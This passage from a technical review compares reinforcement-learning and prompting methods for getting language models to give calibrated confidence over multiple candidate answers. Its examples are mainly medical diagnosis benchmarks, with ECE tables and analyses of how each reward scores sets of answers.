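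The DDXPlus Brier score improved by only 0.01, about the gain expected from removing an average error of 0.10, since the Brier score squares errors. The training therefore corrected the model's general level of confidence but did little to help it tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

On HotPotQA, the set-level error hardly changed. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to write confidences that add up to 1. Training allowed lower totals, but the model rarely produced them, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples.

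Not every list can have had a total confidence of 1. If they all had, with fewer than 30% of them hits, the set ECE would have been above 0.70. The reported 0.44 means that the total averaged at most about 0.74, which is still far too high.

The form of the penalty may also have contributed. If a model is overconfident by 0.15 in each of three competing answers, the individual errors reduce the average reward by only $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, while one more correct answer adds a full point. A Brier penalty on the total confidence would subtract $0.45^2 = 0.2025$, nine times as much. Puri and colleagues did not test this penalty.

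Listing answers also hurt the calibration of the first answer on these questions. Its ECE was 0.31 after multi-answer RLCR, compared with 0.13 after single-answer RLCR.

### Spreading confidence over the whole answer space

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, prompt a model to reason about every possible answer and write a probability for each. For open-ended questions, the list ends with "none of the above", whose probability covers all the unlisted answers. The prompt resembles verbalized sampling, but its purpose is to estimate which answer is correct, not to produce varied outputs.

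They compared this prompt with one asking for a single answer and its confidence and another asking for two guesses with probabilities. In each case, they measured the calibration of the highest-ranked answer. On 644 open-ended diagnosis cases, selected to include only those GPT-5 could solve, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.26 with a single confidence, 0.17 with two guesses and 0.03 with the full distribution. But on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, DeepSeek-V3 was better calibrated with a single confidence (ECE of 0.03) than with the full distribution (0.10).

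Wang and colleagues then trained small Qwen3 models with RLCR's reward, starting from either an instruct or a base model. The table gives the ECE on three multiple-choice datasets. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and MedXpertQA consists of medical questions so hard that the models answered only about 20% of them correctly.

| Starting model and dataset | One answer | Two guesses | Full distribution |
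|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, MedQA | 0.091 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.052 |
| Instruct, MedXpertQA | 0.688 | 0.581 | 0.451 |
| Base, MedQA | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Base, MMLU-Pro | 0.174 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| Base, MedXpertQA | 0.607 | 0.458 | 0.407 |

The full distribution gave the lowest error in every row, but the error on the hardest questions was still very large. On the open-ended diagnosis cases, training reduced the error to 0.10 with the full distribution and to 0.36 with a single confidence, at similar accuracy.

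These results don't establish that the rest of the distribution is calibrated. The reward uses only the confidence in the chosen answer, so the other entries matter only because the probabilities must add up to 1. For the patient with four possible diagnoses, a model that wrote the true probabilities would get the same reward as one that wrote 0.50 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.30 for D. A reader of the second list would worry far too much about D and too little about B. Scoring every entry would fix this problem.

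If the probability given for "none of the above" were accurate, subtracting it from 1 would tell users how likely the listed answers are to include the correct one. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether it is accurate.

### Dividing the credit for repeated diagnoses

Multi-answer training puts the whole set in one reply. A developer can instead keep one answer per sample and change how training divides credit among the samples. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to predict which diagnoses doctors will record at a patient's next hospital visit. Doctors usually record several, so several answers are correct.

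During training, the model writes a group of samples for each patient, and each sample names one diagnosis. A correct sample gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of samples in the group that name the same diagnosis, and a wrong one gets 0. The group's total reward is therefore the number of distinct correct diagnoses.

Suppose a patient's record contains both heart failure and diabetes, and six of eight samples name heart failure, one names diabetes and one is wrong. Each heart-failure sample earns 1/6, the diabetes sample earns 1 and the wrong sample earns 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.25. It therefore makes the diabetes answer more likely, the wrong answer less likely and the heart-failure answer slightly less likely, even though heart failure is a correct diagnosis. With an ordinary correctness reward, all seven correct samples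 would earn 1, and training would strengthen them equally.

The number of times a diagnosis appears in the group estimates its current probability. The rule is therefore the same, apart from a constant factor, as the inverse probability scaling that Sinha and colleagues tested on puzzles. It has the same weakness in small groups. If all eight samples are heart failure, each gets a reward of 1/8, so the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about diabetes.

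Zhang and colleagues therefore add supervised training. They keep the reasoning from one of the model's sampled responses, replace its final diagnosis with another correct one from the patient's record, and train the model to produce that diagnosis. This can teach the model diagnoses it never sampled.

In tests on two collections of hospital records, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, the CARing system's 30 highest-ranked diagnoses included 46.0% and 46.5% of those recorded at the next visit. CGL, an earlier model trained on the same kind of records, reached 41.5% and 40.0%. These figures measure set recall, which the multi-answer experiments did not report.

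This improvement can't be attributed to the divided reward alone, because CARing also represents diseases with specially designed tokens, trains on descriptions written by a larger language model and combines the rankings from several chains of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues removed components one at a time and report that the results support complementary roles for the divided reward and the added supervised training.

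CARing gives each diagnosis a total score based on its positions in the separate rankings. These scores don't provide a confidence for the set as a whole, and a developer would have to fit them to observed outcomes before reading them as probabilities.

### Rewarding samples for agreeing

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence from agreement among a model's samples, instead of using the confidence the model states, and trains the model to make that agreement informative. Yu and colleagues argue that stated confidence is unstable, because a Llama model trained with RLCR often stated different confidences in samples that gave the same answer. Damani and colleagues, however, had found mostly similar values when their own model assessed one fixed answer repeatedly.

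Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR) adds a second reward to the one for correctness. For a correct sample, this reward is the fraction of the other samples that agree with it. For a wrong sample, it is the fraction that disagree. Correct answers should then fall into one answer class and wrong answers into many, so a user can recognize a doubtful question by its varied answers. The confidence score is one divided by the effective number of answer classes.

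Yu and colleagues trained three model families on HotPotQA and tested them on that dataset and three others. The table gives the average ECE.

| Model family | Before this training | RLVR | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.130 |

CSR had the lowest error in every family, though another method that trains stated confidence came within 0.003 of it for Mistral. RLCR's scores are for stated confidence, while the other columns use agreement as the measure of confidence, so the comparison is between complete methods, not only rewards.

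This approach suits questions with one correct answer, where agreement among correct samples has no downside. When several answers are correct, a model earns a higher agreement reward by giving only one of them. The table compares three ways of scoring eight correct samples.

| Eight correct samples | Correctness reward, total | Divided credit, total | Agreement reward, average |
|---|---|---|---|
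| The same answer eight times | 8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two answers, four times each | 8 | 2 | 0.43 |
| Eight different answers | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A model that split its replies to a question about headache drugs evenly between acetaminophen and ibuprofen would get a higher reward if it gave only one of them. The confidence score has the same bias, since it would be 0.50 for the even split although every reply is correct. Yu and colleagues acknowledge part of this by showing that the agreement reward favours collapse onto a single answer when nearly all samples are correct. They did not test questions chosen for having several correct answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

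The agreement reward also causes a problem when a question has a single, unknown answer. The reward rises linearly with agreement, so unlike the Brier penalty it isn't a proper scoring rule. For the patient with four possible diagnoses, if correctness and agreement have equal weight, a model that always names A receives an average reward of 1.00, while a model that names each disease with its true probability receives 0.95. The first model gets the higher reward even though its confidence is 1.00 and it is right half the time. If agreement has twice the weight, the second model's reward is slightly higher, so the outcome depends on the weights, which Yu and colleagues change during training.

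### Starting from a preference-tuned model

Puri and colleagues compared multi-answer training with models trained on correctness rewards, not with preference-tuned models. The rise from 0.62 to 0.79 on DDXPlus is therefore an improvement over single-answer RLVR. It is reasonable to expect a similar gain for a preference-tuned model that keeps repeating one diagnosis, but this is an inference.

Some of the single-answer experiments started from finished assistants. Wang and colleagues' instruct model had an ECE of 0.22 on MedQA when it stated one answer and its confidence, and 0.09 after training with RLCR's reward. Yu and colleagues also started from an instruct model, applying RLCR to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Calibration rewards can thus improve stated confidence after a developer's usual post-training, of which preference tuning may be only one part. These experiments did not measure whether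 the models' lists contained more correct answers.

A preference-tuned model might be harder to train on lists than a base model. If tuning has made a valid diagnosis so unlikely that it never appears in the training samples, a reward for correct answers can't strengthen it, and the developer would need supervised examples like those in CARing. But asking for a list might make the diagnosis appear again, as list prompts did for many correct answers in the verbalized sampling experiments. A developer could test which happens by applying the same multi-answer training to a supervised fine-tuned model and its DPO version, then comparing their set recall and set ECE.
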